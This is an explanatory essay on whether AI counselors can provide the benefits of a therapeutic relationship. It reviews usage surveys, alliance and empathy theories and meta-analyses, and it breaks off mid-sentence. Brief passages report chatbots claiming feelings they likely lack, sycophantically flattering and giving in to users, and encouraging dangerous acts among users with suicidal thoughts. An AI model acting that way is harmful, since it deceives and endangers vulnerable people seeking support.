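# Can an AI counselor provide the benefits of a therapeutic relationship when the relationship is one-sided?

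## What AI counselors are and what "one-sided" means

An AI counselor is a conversational program that people use for emotional or psychological support. Some companies and universities build programs for this purpose, but many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT instead. One American who was in therapy at the time told researchers in 2026 that they use a chatbot to come down from panic attacks because they do not want to burden others. Another said that if they turned to people for support, they would have to make themselves useful in return, which a chatbot does not require.

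*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for support. Their most common reason for choosing AI was reluctance to burden or worry another person (62.4 percent), which they picked about twice as often as the price of professional help (30.7 percent). Most had other support. 71.3 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 40.1 percent said they had no one they trusted to talk to. The survey listed more reasons about other people than about access to care, which may have skewed the ranking, and people with recent mental health problems are not typical users.

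That preference seems to conflict with a common view of counseling. Clients often credit their relationship with the therapist, as well as the techniques, for helping them, and a relationship is normally mutual. An AI counselor offers something that feels like a relationship, but there may be nobody on the other side who cares. Whether it can still provide the benefits of a relationship depends on what the relationship does in ordinary therapy and what is lost when a program replaces the therapist.

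### Kinds of AI counselor

The oldest kind is the rule-based chatbot, which follows dialogue that people wrote in advance. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's sentences and rephrasing them. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, recount that people felt ELIZA truly understood them and asked for time alone with it. Early versions of the mental health apps Woebot and Wysa also used prewritten dialogue. The program sorts the user's answer into one branch of a decision tree and returns the line its writers prepared for that branch, often as part of an exercise from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Such a program cannot produce a sentence that nobody vetted, but it also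 has no response prepared for a problem its writers did not foresee.

A generative chatbot writes each reply afresh with a large language model, a statistical model that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some generative chatbots are purpose-built for mental health, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot and Slingshot AI's Ash. "Purpose-built" has no settled meaning, but *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum. Developers must train the underlying model further on mental health concerns and add guardrails and pre-release tests specific to mental health. When they reward some replies over others in training, the reward must track health improvement and clinical appropriateness, not only how long people stay or how satisfied they say they are. Three of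 the paper's four authors list Slingshot AI as an affiliation, so the definition also describes their own product. It is still reasonable, because an outsider could in principle check its requirements.

The rest are general-purpose chatbots, which dominate everyday use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who use chatbots for their mental health. Of these, 239 used ChatGPT and seven used Replika, a companion app. The researchers recruited through social media, newspaper articles and lectures, so the exact shares are unreliable, but recruitment probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. They also surveyed 73 psychology students who use chatbots for their mental health. The students' most common reason was that the chatbot is always available, and nearly half said they found it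 easier to talk to than a real person. Of the 42 students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about these conversations.

### How many people use them

Roughly one in ten American adults uses a chatbot as a counselor, according to two 2026 surveys. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 16 percent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, including people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Nine percent had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion, which is much closer to counseling. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10 percent of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship.

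KFF's broader figure was higher among younger people, at 28 percent of adults under 30 compared with 8 percent of those aged 50 and over. The share of adolescents and young adults who seek mental health advice from chatbots rose from 13.1 to 19.2 percent in a single year, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

Much higher figures are also reported, but they usually describe a narrower group. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI had used it for this purpose, including almost half of those in severe distress. Bernaerts and colleagues cite earlier American surveys that found 24 and 35 percent, and one that found 49 percent among people with an ongoing psychological condition. Differences in wording and recruitment probably explain more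 of this spread than differences in behavior.

### What a relationship contributes to therapy

Psychotherapy researchers sort the things that help a client into specific and common factors. Specific factors are techniques that belong to one therapy, such as the thought record in CBT. The client writes down an upsetting situation, the thought that came with it, the evidence for and against that thought, and then a more balanced version. Common factors are present in every therapy. They include empathy, the hope of getting better, and the working relationship between client and therapist, which researchers call the alliance.

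If specific factors account for most of therapy's benefit, the absence of a second person hardly matters, because a program can present a thought record about as well as a therapist can. If common factors account for most of it, the case for AI counselors depends on whether those factors require a second person or only the impression of one.

The standard definition of the alliance comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin, who in 1979 described it as a bond between client and therapist, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks, meaning what the two will do to reach those goals. Clients rate statements about each part in the Working Alliance Inventory, the most used questionnaire. Typical statements are that the therapist likes the client (bond), that the two are working toward aims they have both accepted (goals), and that the client thinks they are going about the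 problem in the right way (tasks).

Researchers have adapted these statements for programs, sometimes changing little more than the name. Van Swearingen and colleagues had users of Ash rate how often they and Ash were working toward goals they had agreed on. But the three parts do not transfer equally well. A program can keep track of a goal across a conversation and suggest sensible steps toward it. The bond statement, however, describes the counselor's attitude, and a user can give it the highest rating while being wrong about whether the program has that attitude.

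### Four senses of "one-sided"

People who call the relationship with a chatbot one-sided may be making any of four separate claims: only one party shares anything private, only one owes the other anything, only one feels anything, or only one gives anything up. Ordinary therapy is already one-sided in the first sense and largely in the second.

Disclosure in therapy is mostly one-sided. A client may describe a failing marriage every week for two years and never learn whether the therapist is married. Therapists sometimes mention their own lives, but sparingly and for the client's benefit. This imbalance is an accepted part of therapy, and it helps clients say things that would be hard to tell a friend, who might respond with troubles of their own. An AI counselor has no private life to withhold, but for the user the arrangement is similar.

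Duty in therapy is lopsided too. The therapist owes the client competence, confidentiality and attention. The client owes some notice before canceling and a fee, most of which an insurer or the state may cover. The client doesn't have to ask about the therapist's week or help when the therapist has a crisis. Friendship is different because, as Smith and colleagues point out, support from another person can create a duty to return it, while support from a chatbot creates none. The survey participant who spoke of payment was describing this duty, and a human therapist would also have removed most of it. An AI counselor differs from a therapist because a program cannot owe anyone anything, so whatever the user is due has to come from the people who make and sell it.

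People can feel that they owe something even when they don't, though. A volunteer in *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* described people who text the line and apologize for making the volunteer listen, even though that is the volunteer's role. It seems to trouble them that a person is bearing something for them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from one user who praises a chatbot for never asking for anything in return, and accounts from others who feel guilty about leaving theirs. People seem to feel a duty when they have the impression that somebody is there who could mind, whether or not they owe anything.

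A therapist can grow fond of a client, worry about them between sessions, or keep thinking about their story on the way home. A bored therapist may just go through the motions, but clients know that a therapist can care about them. There is no good evidence that current chatbots feel anything similar. Some users notice the absence. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of people who had turned to ChatGPT, a 29-year-old woman found the answers helpful but kept feeling that ChatGPT was not a real person and could not understand how she felt. Other users get a misleading impression from the chatbot itself. Nearly half of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had come across an AI that claimed to have feelings or thoughts, and about half of those said it should not do that.

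A therapist also gives something up to help a client, and a chatbot does not. The therapist spends an hour that no one else can then have, listens to distressing things, gets tired, and is professionally accountable for mistakes. A company pays for the computing behind a chatbot's reply, but the chatbot itself gives up nothing. People who fear being a burden are looking for this asymmetry. Another woman in the ChatGPT study, aged 32, liked getting an immediate answer without feeling like a burden to another person. The participant with panic attacks already had a therapist, to whom they owed very little support, so moving to a chatbot changed little about their duties, but it meant that nobody had to bear the burden of helping them.

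Smith and colleagues see the same fact as a loss. A chatbot has no tangible needs, so its user never gets to support it or make sacrifices for it, which is one way people benefit from close relationships. The user also doesn't change the chatbot much, because what they type affects its replies but not the underlying model. Smith and colleagues are writing about chatbots as friends or lovers, and explicitly exclude therapy chatbots. Their argument is a serious objection to those relationships, but a much weaker one to an AI counselor, because clients don't go to therapy to make sacrifices for the therapist.

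### Three questions, and how to read the numbers

Whether this kind of one-sided help works is three questions. Do users' symptoms improve? Do they feel they have a relationship with the program? Does that feeling contribute to any improvement?

To tell whether an AI counselor reduces symptoms, researchers need a comparison group, since many people who seek help in a bad month would feel better a month later anyway. Users' own reports are strong evidence of whether they feel a relationship, and some clearly do, even with scripted programs. A participant in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study of Woebot and Wysa, felt looked after by Woebot and even somewhat bonded to it. Whether the feeling contributes to improvement is much harder to establish. A program could reduce symptoms and make users feel a relationship without the feeling causing any of the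 improvement. Someone might recover through the exercises and grow fond of the program that set them, or recover first and then feel warmly toward it out of gratitude. The feeling matters only if the program produces it and it in turn produces some of the improvement, which statisticians call mediation.

Much of the evidence is in the form of effect sizes. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread; *g* is nearly the same, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 percent of the lower group. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful AI behavior, such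 as encouragement of something dangerous, than those who had not, with a *d* of 0.57. Effect sizes can also describe change over time. Van Swearingen and colleagues found that Ash users' satisfaction with life rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10 in four weeks, a *d* of 0.20. They had no comparison group, so they could not determine why it rose.

A correlation, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables move together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that is associated with the other. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, warmth from the AI correlated with good outcomes at 0.36, which squares to about 13 percent. The correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy is a little under 0.3, or about 8 percent. For Ash, measures of use such as active days and minutes accounted for between 0.58 and 2.15 percent of the variation in later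 scores that starting scores did not explain. None of these figures establishes causation, because people who feel better may, for example, open the app more often.

Most of the research uses two questionnaires to measure symptoms. The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine items about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Scores from 5 are mild, from 10 moderate, from 15 moderately severe and from 20 severe. Clinicians commonly treat a change of about 5 points as noticeable to a patient. The GAD-7, for anxiety, has seven items scored the same way, for a maximum of 21. Its thresholds are 5, 10 and 15, and a change of about 4 points is usually considered meaningful. Effect sizes can make a small change in points look larger than it is. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5, a medium effect of 0.5 is a change of 2.5 points, which is half the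 change a patient would be expected to notice.

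## Which parts of a helping relationship need someone who cares

Psychologists disagree about how relationships help people recover. Bruce Wampold, a psychologist who has studied the question for decades, acknowledges in *Healing in a Social Context* (2021) that the theory is not well developed. Existing theories describe mechanisms that require different things of a counselor. Some require only that the client perceive something, such as being understood. Others require the counselor to behave competently. A few seem to require a counselor who feels something, chooses to help or gives something up, which an AI counselor may be unable to do.

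### Rogers's conditions

The best-known theory, published by the American psychologist Carl Rogers in 1957, proposes six conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for therapy to change someone. Two people must be in psychological contact, and the client must be vulnerable or anxious. The therapist must be genuine, so that what they show matches what they feel. They must also understand the client's experience empathically and accept the client regardless of what the client says or does, which Rogers called unconditional positive regard. The client must perceive this acceptance and empathy, at least to a minimal degree.

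That last condition lets both sides of the argument over AI draw on Rogers. A therapist's empathy does nothing for a client who never notices it, so one could argue that a program only needs to give the client the right impression. But Rogers also required something of the therapist's actual experience. Three of the conditions concern it, and genuineness specifically excludes a performance. A therapist who is bored and acts fascinated does not meet that condition, however well they act, and neither does a chatbot that feels nothing but tells a user it is moved by their story. A chatbot that says plainly that it is a program is at least honest, but genuineness in Rogers's sense also requires an inner experience for the outward behavior to match.

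Only the expression of a therapist's feelings reaches the client, but the real feeling may still matter because people can't fake acceptance for long. A therapist who dislikes a client will eventually sigh or look at the clock. If so, the feeling matters because it reliably produces the right behavior, and a program that produces the same behavior by other means could do without it. Research on human therapists hardly tests this, because it mostly measures impressions. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that the alliance is stronger where people perceive more empathy and genuineness in the therapist, but it can't show whether a real feeling adds anything to the perception of one.

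### Wampold's three pathways

In Wampold's contextual model, the relationship plays several roles. *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?* (Wampold, 2015) describes therapy as starting with an initial bond. Patients judge very quickly whether they can trust a therapist, and more of them drop out after the first session than at any other point. Once there is some trust, therapy can help through a real relationship with the therapist, through the patient's expectations, and through the specific ingredients of the treatment.

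Expectations change when the therapist gives the client a better explanation of their trouble. Someone who mistakes panic attacks for heart failure might learn that they are false alarms, which fade if the person stays where they are. The client has to accept the explanation, and it has to come with something to do, so that they start to believe they can cope. Specific ingredients are what the client then does, such as questioning a gloomy thought or trying to get on better with a relative. Many advocates of particular therapies believe that each technique corrects a specific psychological deficit. Wampold thinks the techniques work because they get people to do something healthy, and that many different techniques can do this.

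Neither of these pathways obviously needs a counselor who cares. A program can explain panic well and suggest sensible exercises, and the client can believe the explanation and do the exercises. However, *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Zac Imel, who say that the therapist must believe in the treatment and the client must believe that the therapist understands them. A program may have no beliefs about its treatment. But a therapist's conviction presumably helps by making the explanation more persuasive, and generative chatbots are good at explaining things fluently and confidently.

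The model also implies that warmth alone is a weak treatment. In an interview reproduced with extracts from the 2015 article, Wampold says that supportive therapy, in which an empathic therapist offers no explanation or plan, works much better than nothing but less well on specific problems than a structured treatment. He also thinks CBT loses much of its effect without warmth. A person who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a bad day and receives only sympathy is getting something like supportive therapy. Even if the sympathy were real, they would be missing most of what Wampold thinks makes therapy work.

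### The real relationship

The remaining pathway, the real relationship, is harder for a program to provide. Wampold takes the idea from the psychologist Charles Gelso, who uses the term for the personal relationship between therapist and client. Its strength depends on how far "each is genuine with the other" and sees the other as they really are. Gelso separates it from the working alliance and from transference, the feelings about other people that a client carries over to the therapist. Wampold argues that contact with an empathic, caring person is healthy in itself, especially for people whose social lives are impoverished or chaotic. The contact is also unusually safe, because a client can admit to an affair, for example, without risking that the therapist will end the relationship.

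A chatbot can supply the safety and satisfy part of the usual questionnaire, the Real Relationship Inventory. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Congruence/genuineness* reports that one item is "I am able to be myself with my therapist." Many users could truthfully agree with that about ChatGPT. Realism requires the user to see the chatbot as it is, which a user who believes it loves them probably doesn't. A user who sees it as a program meets the requirement, but then can't easily regard it as a caring person. Gelso's definition requires two parties who are genuine with each other, so if nobody is there, there is no real relationship.

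Wampold's argument that connection benefits health relies partly on research showing that perceived loneliness is a risk factor for early death. A chatbot might well make someone feel less lonely, but it still may not give them the practical help that friends can. A friend may notice that someone has stopped answering the phone, or drive them to a hospital. If some of the harm of loneliness comes from lacking that kind of help, reducing the feeling would remove only part of the harm.

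### What warmth on instruction can do

Placebo experiments offer a partial test of whether behavior is enough, because researchers can tell clinicians how warm to be. Wampold describes a trial by Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues in patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Some received only their usual care. The rest had sham acupuncture twice a week for three weeks, with a device that seems to pierce the skin but doesn't. For half of these patients, the acupuncturist explained the procedure matter-of-factly and showed no warmth. For the others, the acupuncturist began the treatment by spending about 45 minutes asking with interest about their symptoms, how the symptoms affected their lives and what they thought caused them, but gave no advice. The share of patients who improved moderately or substantially was 3 percent with usual care, 20 percent with the cool acupuncturist and 37 percent with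 the warm one.

The same acupuncturists worked in both conditions, so the difference came from what the researchers instructed them to do, not from some patients having kinder practitioners. In another experiment in Wampold's review, Lauren Howe and colleagues pricked participants' skin with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and had a physician apply an inert cream. The bump shrank fastest when the physician was both warm and competent, and slowest when the physician was neither.

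These results support the view that a practitioner's behavior produces much of the benefit, but they don't show that a program could replace the practitioner. The warm acupuncturists also spent more time with their patients, and people who act interested for 45 minutes often become interested. Every patient knew that a person was giving them attention. A program could copy the words used in the warm condition, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect would remain if patients knew that no person had spoken them.

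### Rupture and repair

Many therapists think that repairing ruptures, which are strains in the alliance between therapist and client, is part of the treatment. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) describes two common signs of a rupture. In a withdrawal, the client shuts down or hides what they feel, perhaps by agreeing to an exercise they think is pointless. In a confrontation, the client complains about the therapist or tries to take control. To repair the rupture, the therapist acknowledges it, asks about it and works out what the client needed. Sometimes explaining the reason for a task or changing the task is enough.

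*Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients, compared patients who repaired a rupture with patients who didn't. Zilcha-Mano and Muran report that those who repaired one tended to have better outcomes. Patients may even benefit more from a repaired rupture than from having none, according to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018). But people who are better at relationships, or already recovering, may find repair easier, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes.

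On Bordin's account, a rupture is a disagreement about goals or tasks, or a loss of trust, and a competent program can repair much of that. If a user types that the thought records are making things worse, the chatbot can apologize, ask what went wrong and suggest something else. It will do badly when a user withdraws if it can't tell that "fine, I'll try it" is insincere, but that is a limit of its skill, and human therapists miss such signs too.

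Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022) add another account in *Introduction*, in which a rupture is also a breakdown in how client and therapist negotiate their needs. Each wants some independence and some closeness, and these can conflict. The client learns how to press for what they need with someone who has needs too. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot has no needs to negotiate. It is also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user, so it often gives in before a rupture can happen. A user who comes to expect an instant apology for a complaint has learned little that will help them deal with an offended sister.

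Developers could make a program that doesn't give in to the client, and practice with it might be useful in the way that role-play is. But if a client is convinced that anger drives people away, a therapist can disprove this by being hurt or annoyed and still coming back the next week. A program that can't be hurt and can't leave doesn't provide that evidence. Of the mechanisms in these theories, this one has the strongest case for needing a second person.

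Zilcha-Mano and Muran suggest that people who already form satisfying relationships will have few ruptures with a therapist, that a simple explanation can usually mend these, and that their therapy can concentrate on other things. They suggest making work on ruptures the main treatment for people with severe difficulties in relationships, who may distrust the therapist's goodwill from the start. Nobody has yet tested this typology in a trial. If it is right, having an AI instead of a person matters most for people who struggle with relationships and least for someone with good friends who wants help with panic attacks.

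In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) think chatbots mainly reflect users' own thoughts back in better order, which can calm people and reduce symptoms. For example, if a user is overwhelmed by their mother's decline, a chatbot might name both their concern for her and their fear about what her decline means for them. They argue that lasting change in how people see themselves and others often takes an encounter with another person, who can see what we can't see in ourselves. They accept that much human therapy doesn't achieve this either, and that whether chatbots can is an open empirical question.

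They conflate two things that a therapist provides. One is an outside perspective on the client's story. A chatbot has learned from the writing of many other people and can tell a user something they hadn't thought of, provided it doesn't agree too readily. The other is the experience of negotiating with someone who has a life and will of their own.

The table sets out what each mechanism seems to require.

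| Mechanism | What the client must perceive | What the counselor must do | Must the counselor feel, choose or give something up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The explanation is believable and the plan can work | Explain the problem clearly and offer a plan that fits | No |
| Healthy actions | The tasks are worth doing | Suggest suitable tasks and help the client persist | No, unless people persist only for a person |
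| Empathy and acceptance | The counselor understands and accepts them | Respond accurately and without judgment | Yes according to Rogers, but the evidence is mostly about perception |
| Real relationship | The counselor is genuine | Be open and honest | Yes by definition, though the benefit might not depend on it |
| An outside view | The counselor has noticed something they missed | Disagree when there is reason to | Probably not |
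| Repairing a disagreement | The counselor took the objection seriously | Notice the strain and adjust the plan | No |
| Negotiating between two people's needs | The other person could be hurt or leave | Have needs, and stay | Yes |

### The case that someone must care

Philosophers and psychologists have argued most about empathy, and the theories don't settle whether it needs someone who cares. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), claims that empathic AI in medical care is impossible, unethical or both. They distinguish cognitive empathy (recognizing what someone feels) from emotional empathy (resonating with it) and motivational empathy (which moves people to help). They accept that AI may become very good at recognizing emotions, but point out that psychopaths can be good at it too, and use it to manipulate people.

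Their case begins with three benefits of a doctor's empathy. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems emotionally attuned to them. They often hint at a worry first, for example by saying that a headache "just kept coming back", and wait to see whether the doctor responds. They follow treatment more faithfully when they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients cope better and look for help more actively if they feel that their doctor was emotionally present when they got the diagnosis. Each benefit depends on the patient feeling that someone is paying attention to them and worrying about them.

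Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI can't empathize. They take empathy to mean imagining how a particular person feels in a particular situation, guided by one's own emotional response. An AI system, they say, can only apply general rules to a case, and because it has no intention to help anyone, it gives the right response only by accident. They don't base this argument on consciousness, since they think empathy requires a form of social and emotional attention to the other person, not a special inner sensation. They therefore expect their objection to hold even for a future conscious machine.

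The evidence doesn't show that real empathy is necessary. All three benefits depend on what patients perceive, and Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that better outcomes require the patient to *feel* empathized with. Real empathy is necessary only if nothing else can produce that feeling, or if it is wrong to produce it another way. Research on disclosure already casts some doubt on the first condition. People often reveal more to a virtual agent than to a person because they are less afraid of being judged, so at least one benefit that Montemayor and colleagues credit to empathy can also come from the absence of a person. The claim that AI gets things right only by accident is also weak. A system that responds well to thousands of different people does so because of its training, whether or not it intends to help.

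Their ethical argument is stronger. They accept an AI used as a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions and perhaps some CBT exercises, as long as users know what it is. They object to calling it empathy, because health systems that are short of money could use the label to justify replacing people. Patients might then stop expecting another person to respond when they suffer. Good trial results would not resolve this concern, because a chatbot could reduce symptoms and still lower what people expect of hospitals.

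Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that a response that requires no effort or sacrifice can't show its recipient that they are especially important. "Empathy is hard work," Perry said in a talk reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), and people value it because someone has invested time and effort in them. Economists and biologists would call this a costly signal, which is informative because few would send it without meaning it. A friend who gives up a Friday evening to listen couldn't do the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot would respond just as patiently to anybody.

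In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that people use someone's empathy to judge how close that person is to them and how committed they will be in the future. This explains more about friendship than about therapy. A therapist is paid, listens to many clients with similar care, and will stop when the treatment ends, so their attention is a poor sign of lasting commitment. Users can expect a chatbot to answer at 2 a.m. next month whether or not it shows empathy, unless its maker changes it or shuts it down. But a chatbot can provide only more conversation, while a friend's sympathy may predict practical help.

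The effort that empathy takes can also put people off. Those who turn to AI because they don't want to burden anyone may be willing to accept empathy only if it takes no effort to give.

### The case for judging by the recipient's experience

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, leaving aside whether AI can really have empathy. They argue that helping more people feel understood and cared for could improve human welfare. They had previously disagreed in public about whether empathy is a good thing. One of them, the psychologist Paul Bloom, had argued that it biases people toward those who are like them or close to them.

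AI might avoid some of the problems with human empathy. People get tired of empathizing, tend to avoid it with strangers, feel more for members of their own group, and may treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried prompts modeled on classic empathy experiments, ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies. But they tested an early version informally, and we can't infer much from its responses about how a distressed user would receive them. Still, tirelessness is clearly useful in counseling, since somebody who needs to go over the same fear for the thirtieth time may exhaust everyone they know.

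The same paper warns that users could get so used to endless sympathy that ordinary people seem cold, which would make loneliness worse. Unconditional empathy might also support people in treating others badly, for instance by validating a wish to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that Perry may be right that people feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular. They call this an open empirical question, so the two sides disagree more about what experiments will find than about the logic.

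### False beliefs and what users know

If an AI counselor doesn't care about the user but helps because the user believes it does, the benefit depends on a mistake. When the user realizes this, they may lose the benefit and feel foolish or betrayed. A client whose therapist only pretends to care is in a similar position, but many therapists do care, so most clients who believe it are right.

The usual reply is that users know they are talking to a machine. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know this, because it is unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. They compare chatbots to television characters, who can move us even though we know they don't exist. But viewers have feelings about a character without thinking that the character is worried about them. Feeling cared for involves believing that someone else cares, and that belief may be harder to maintain once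 a user knows that the chatbot probably doesn't.

Placebos are a closer comparison. *Open-Label Placebo Is Effective for Chronic Back Pain* (2024) summarizes a randomized trial in which placebo injections reduced patients' pain even though they knew the injections were placebos. Such a treatment can work through the true belief that placebos sometimes help. An AI counselor could similarly work through a user's belief that the program helps people like them, or that it has correctly understood what they wrote, and either belief may be true. Benefits that depend on these beliefs would continue even if the user knew exactly what the program is. The objection applies only to benefits that depend on believing the program cares.

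People don't always separate these beliefs, though. A user can know that a chatbot is software and still respond to it as if somebody were there, particularly if it claims to have feelings, as many do. Some people don't know. Montemayor and colleagues discuss people with dementia who may believe that a machine's empathy is real and feel better for it, and they think such deception is disrespectful enough to justify looking for another way to help. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) also uses the comparison with placebos and suggests that even a clear benefit might not justify using AI for empathy. Evidence of effectiveness can inform that moral judgment but not settle it.

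### What each position predicts

If Montemayor and colleagues are right, AI counselors can help through explanations and exercises, but the apparent relationship should add little. Users who feel a strong bond with a chatbot should improve no more than users who do the same exercises without one, unless the bond helps them keep doing the exercises. Contact with a person should also provide a benefit that improving the chatbot can't.

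If Perry is right, the same words will help less when people think nobody made an effort to write them. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort went into a response, and perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt. This drop in benefit should be largest when someone wants company in their grief or joy, and smaller when they want help understanding what they feel. It should also persist as people get used to chatbots.

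Inzlicht and colleagues would expect improvement to depend on how understood people feel, whether a person or a program responds. Knowing that the counselor is a program should reduce the benefit only to the extent that it makes people feel less understood, and the reduction should shrink as they have more good experiences with AI. On this view, a user's bond with a chatbot should predict improvement about as well as a client's bond with a therapist does.

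None of these predictions depends on whether AI systems have feelings, which remains an open question. An AI that had feelings might be able to meet Rogers's conditions, but users would still have to believe the feelings were real, and a reply that required no effort or sacrifice from it would still lack what Perry thinks people value.

The most useful experiment would give people the same exercises from either a warm chatbot or a neutral one, and tell everyone that it is a program. If the warm version reduced symptoms more, warmth would help even when people know that nobody is behind it. If it made no difference, either warmth helps only when it comes from a person, or it contributes little to recovery at all. The second explanation is possible even in human therapy. Cuijpers (2019) points out that research on how therapies work has always been correlational, and that similar results from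 different therapies don't prove that common factors produce them. A chatbot trial alone could not show which explanation is right, because the chatbot's warmth would add nothing in either case. Researchers would also need to test whether a therapist's warmth helps.

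## What human therapy shows about the alliance and about treatment without a therapist

Researchers have used two methods to study how much the relationship contributes to therapy's benefits. Some measure the alliance in ordinary therapy and check whether clients who rate it highly recover better. Others remove the therapist from a treatment and measure how much of the benefit remains. The first method has found a very reliable correlation, but nobody has settled what causes it. The second gives firmer evidence because researchers can assign people at random, although removing the therapist also removes reminders and explanations as well as the relationship.

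### How strongly the alliance predicts recovery

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), the largest meta-analysis of the alliance, pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.278 in face-to-face therapy (95 percent confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2 percent of the samples showed the opposite pattern. Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28.

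Flückiger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types of therapy in the correlation between alliance and outcome, even though CBT relies heavily on technique. In a stricter analysis that lowered all the correlations slightly, they were 0.20 for CBT, 0.24 for psychodynamic therapy and 0.26 for humanistic therapy. The correlation was weaker for people with substance use problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15).

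The overall correlation of 0.278 corresponds to just under 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. Psychologists often translate a correlation into improvement rates, which makes it look larger. If half of all patients improve, and half have a strong alliance and half a weak one, a correlation of 0.278 means that about 64 in 100 patients with a strong alliance improve, compared with 36 in 100 of the others, a gap of 27.8 percentage points before rounding.

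This translation treats both alliance and improvement as yes-or-no. If both instead vary by degree and follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with above-median alliance would show above-median improvement, compared with 41% of those with below-median alliance. A patient whose alliance is one standard deviation above average would, on average, finish 0.278 standard deviations better off. That is about 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is 5, well short of a noticeable change.

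Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation between alliance and outcome in therapy at a distance (0.275, from 23 samples with 1,178 clients) as in face-to-face therapy. The alliance apparently doesn't require the client and therapist to be in the same room. But many of these clients had a human therapist, whom they reached by email, video or phone, so we can't conclude from this figure that a bond with a program predicts recovery equally well.

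### Does the alliance cause the improvement?

The correlation between alliance and outcome could exist even if the alliance had no effect on outcomes. Improvement could strengthen the alliance. A client whose panic attacks stop in the fourth week has good reason to think the therapist's approach is right, and alliance questionnaires include questions about that. Client traits could also improve both the alliance and the outcome. Someone who trusts people easily and has a supportive family may take to the therapist quickly, and might have recovered quickly with any therapist.

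The timing of the measurements fits the first explanation. The alliance's correlation with outcome was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it within three sessions of the end, by which time patients know whether they are better. But measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway.

If patients' traits or the severity of their illness explained the link between alliance and outcome, adjusting for them should shrink it. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) combined 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Researchers in the original studies had adjusted for patients' characteristics at the start, for what happened in treatment, such as how competently the therapist delivered it, or for both. The correlation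 stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without the adjustments.

That makes the simplest versions of the objection unlikely, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. A client's readiness to change, for example, may not show up in a symptom score or a diagnosis. According to Flückiger and colleagues, differences between therapists account for a considerable part of the link between alliance and outcome, so clients' personalities probably don't explain all of it. But therapists who are good at forming alliances may also be better at other parts of therapy.

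A better way to deal with stable traits is to compare each patient with themselves. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this with records from each of the first seven sessions, covering 5,350 patients in 17 studies from nine countries. They examined what happened after a patient rated the alliance higher than their own usual rating. A trusting personality can't explain any change that followed, because it is the same in every session.

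Patients typically reported their symptoms at the start of a session and rated the alliance at the end. The researchers could therefore estimate an effect in each direction:

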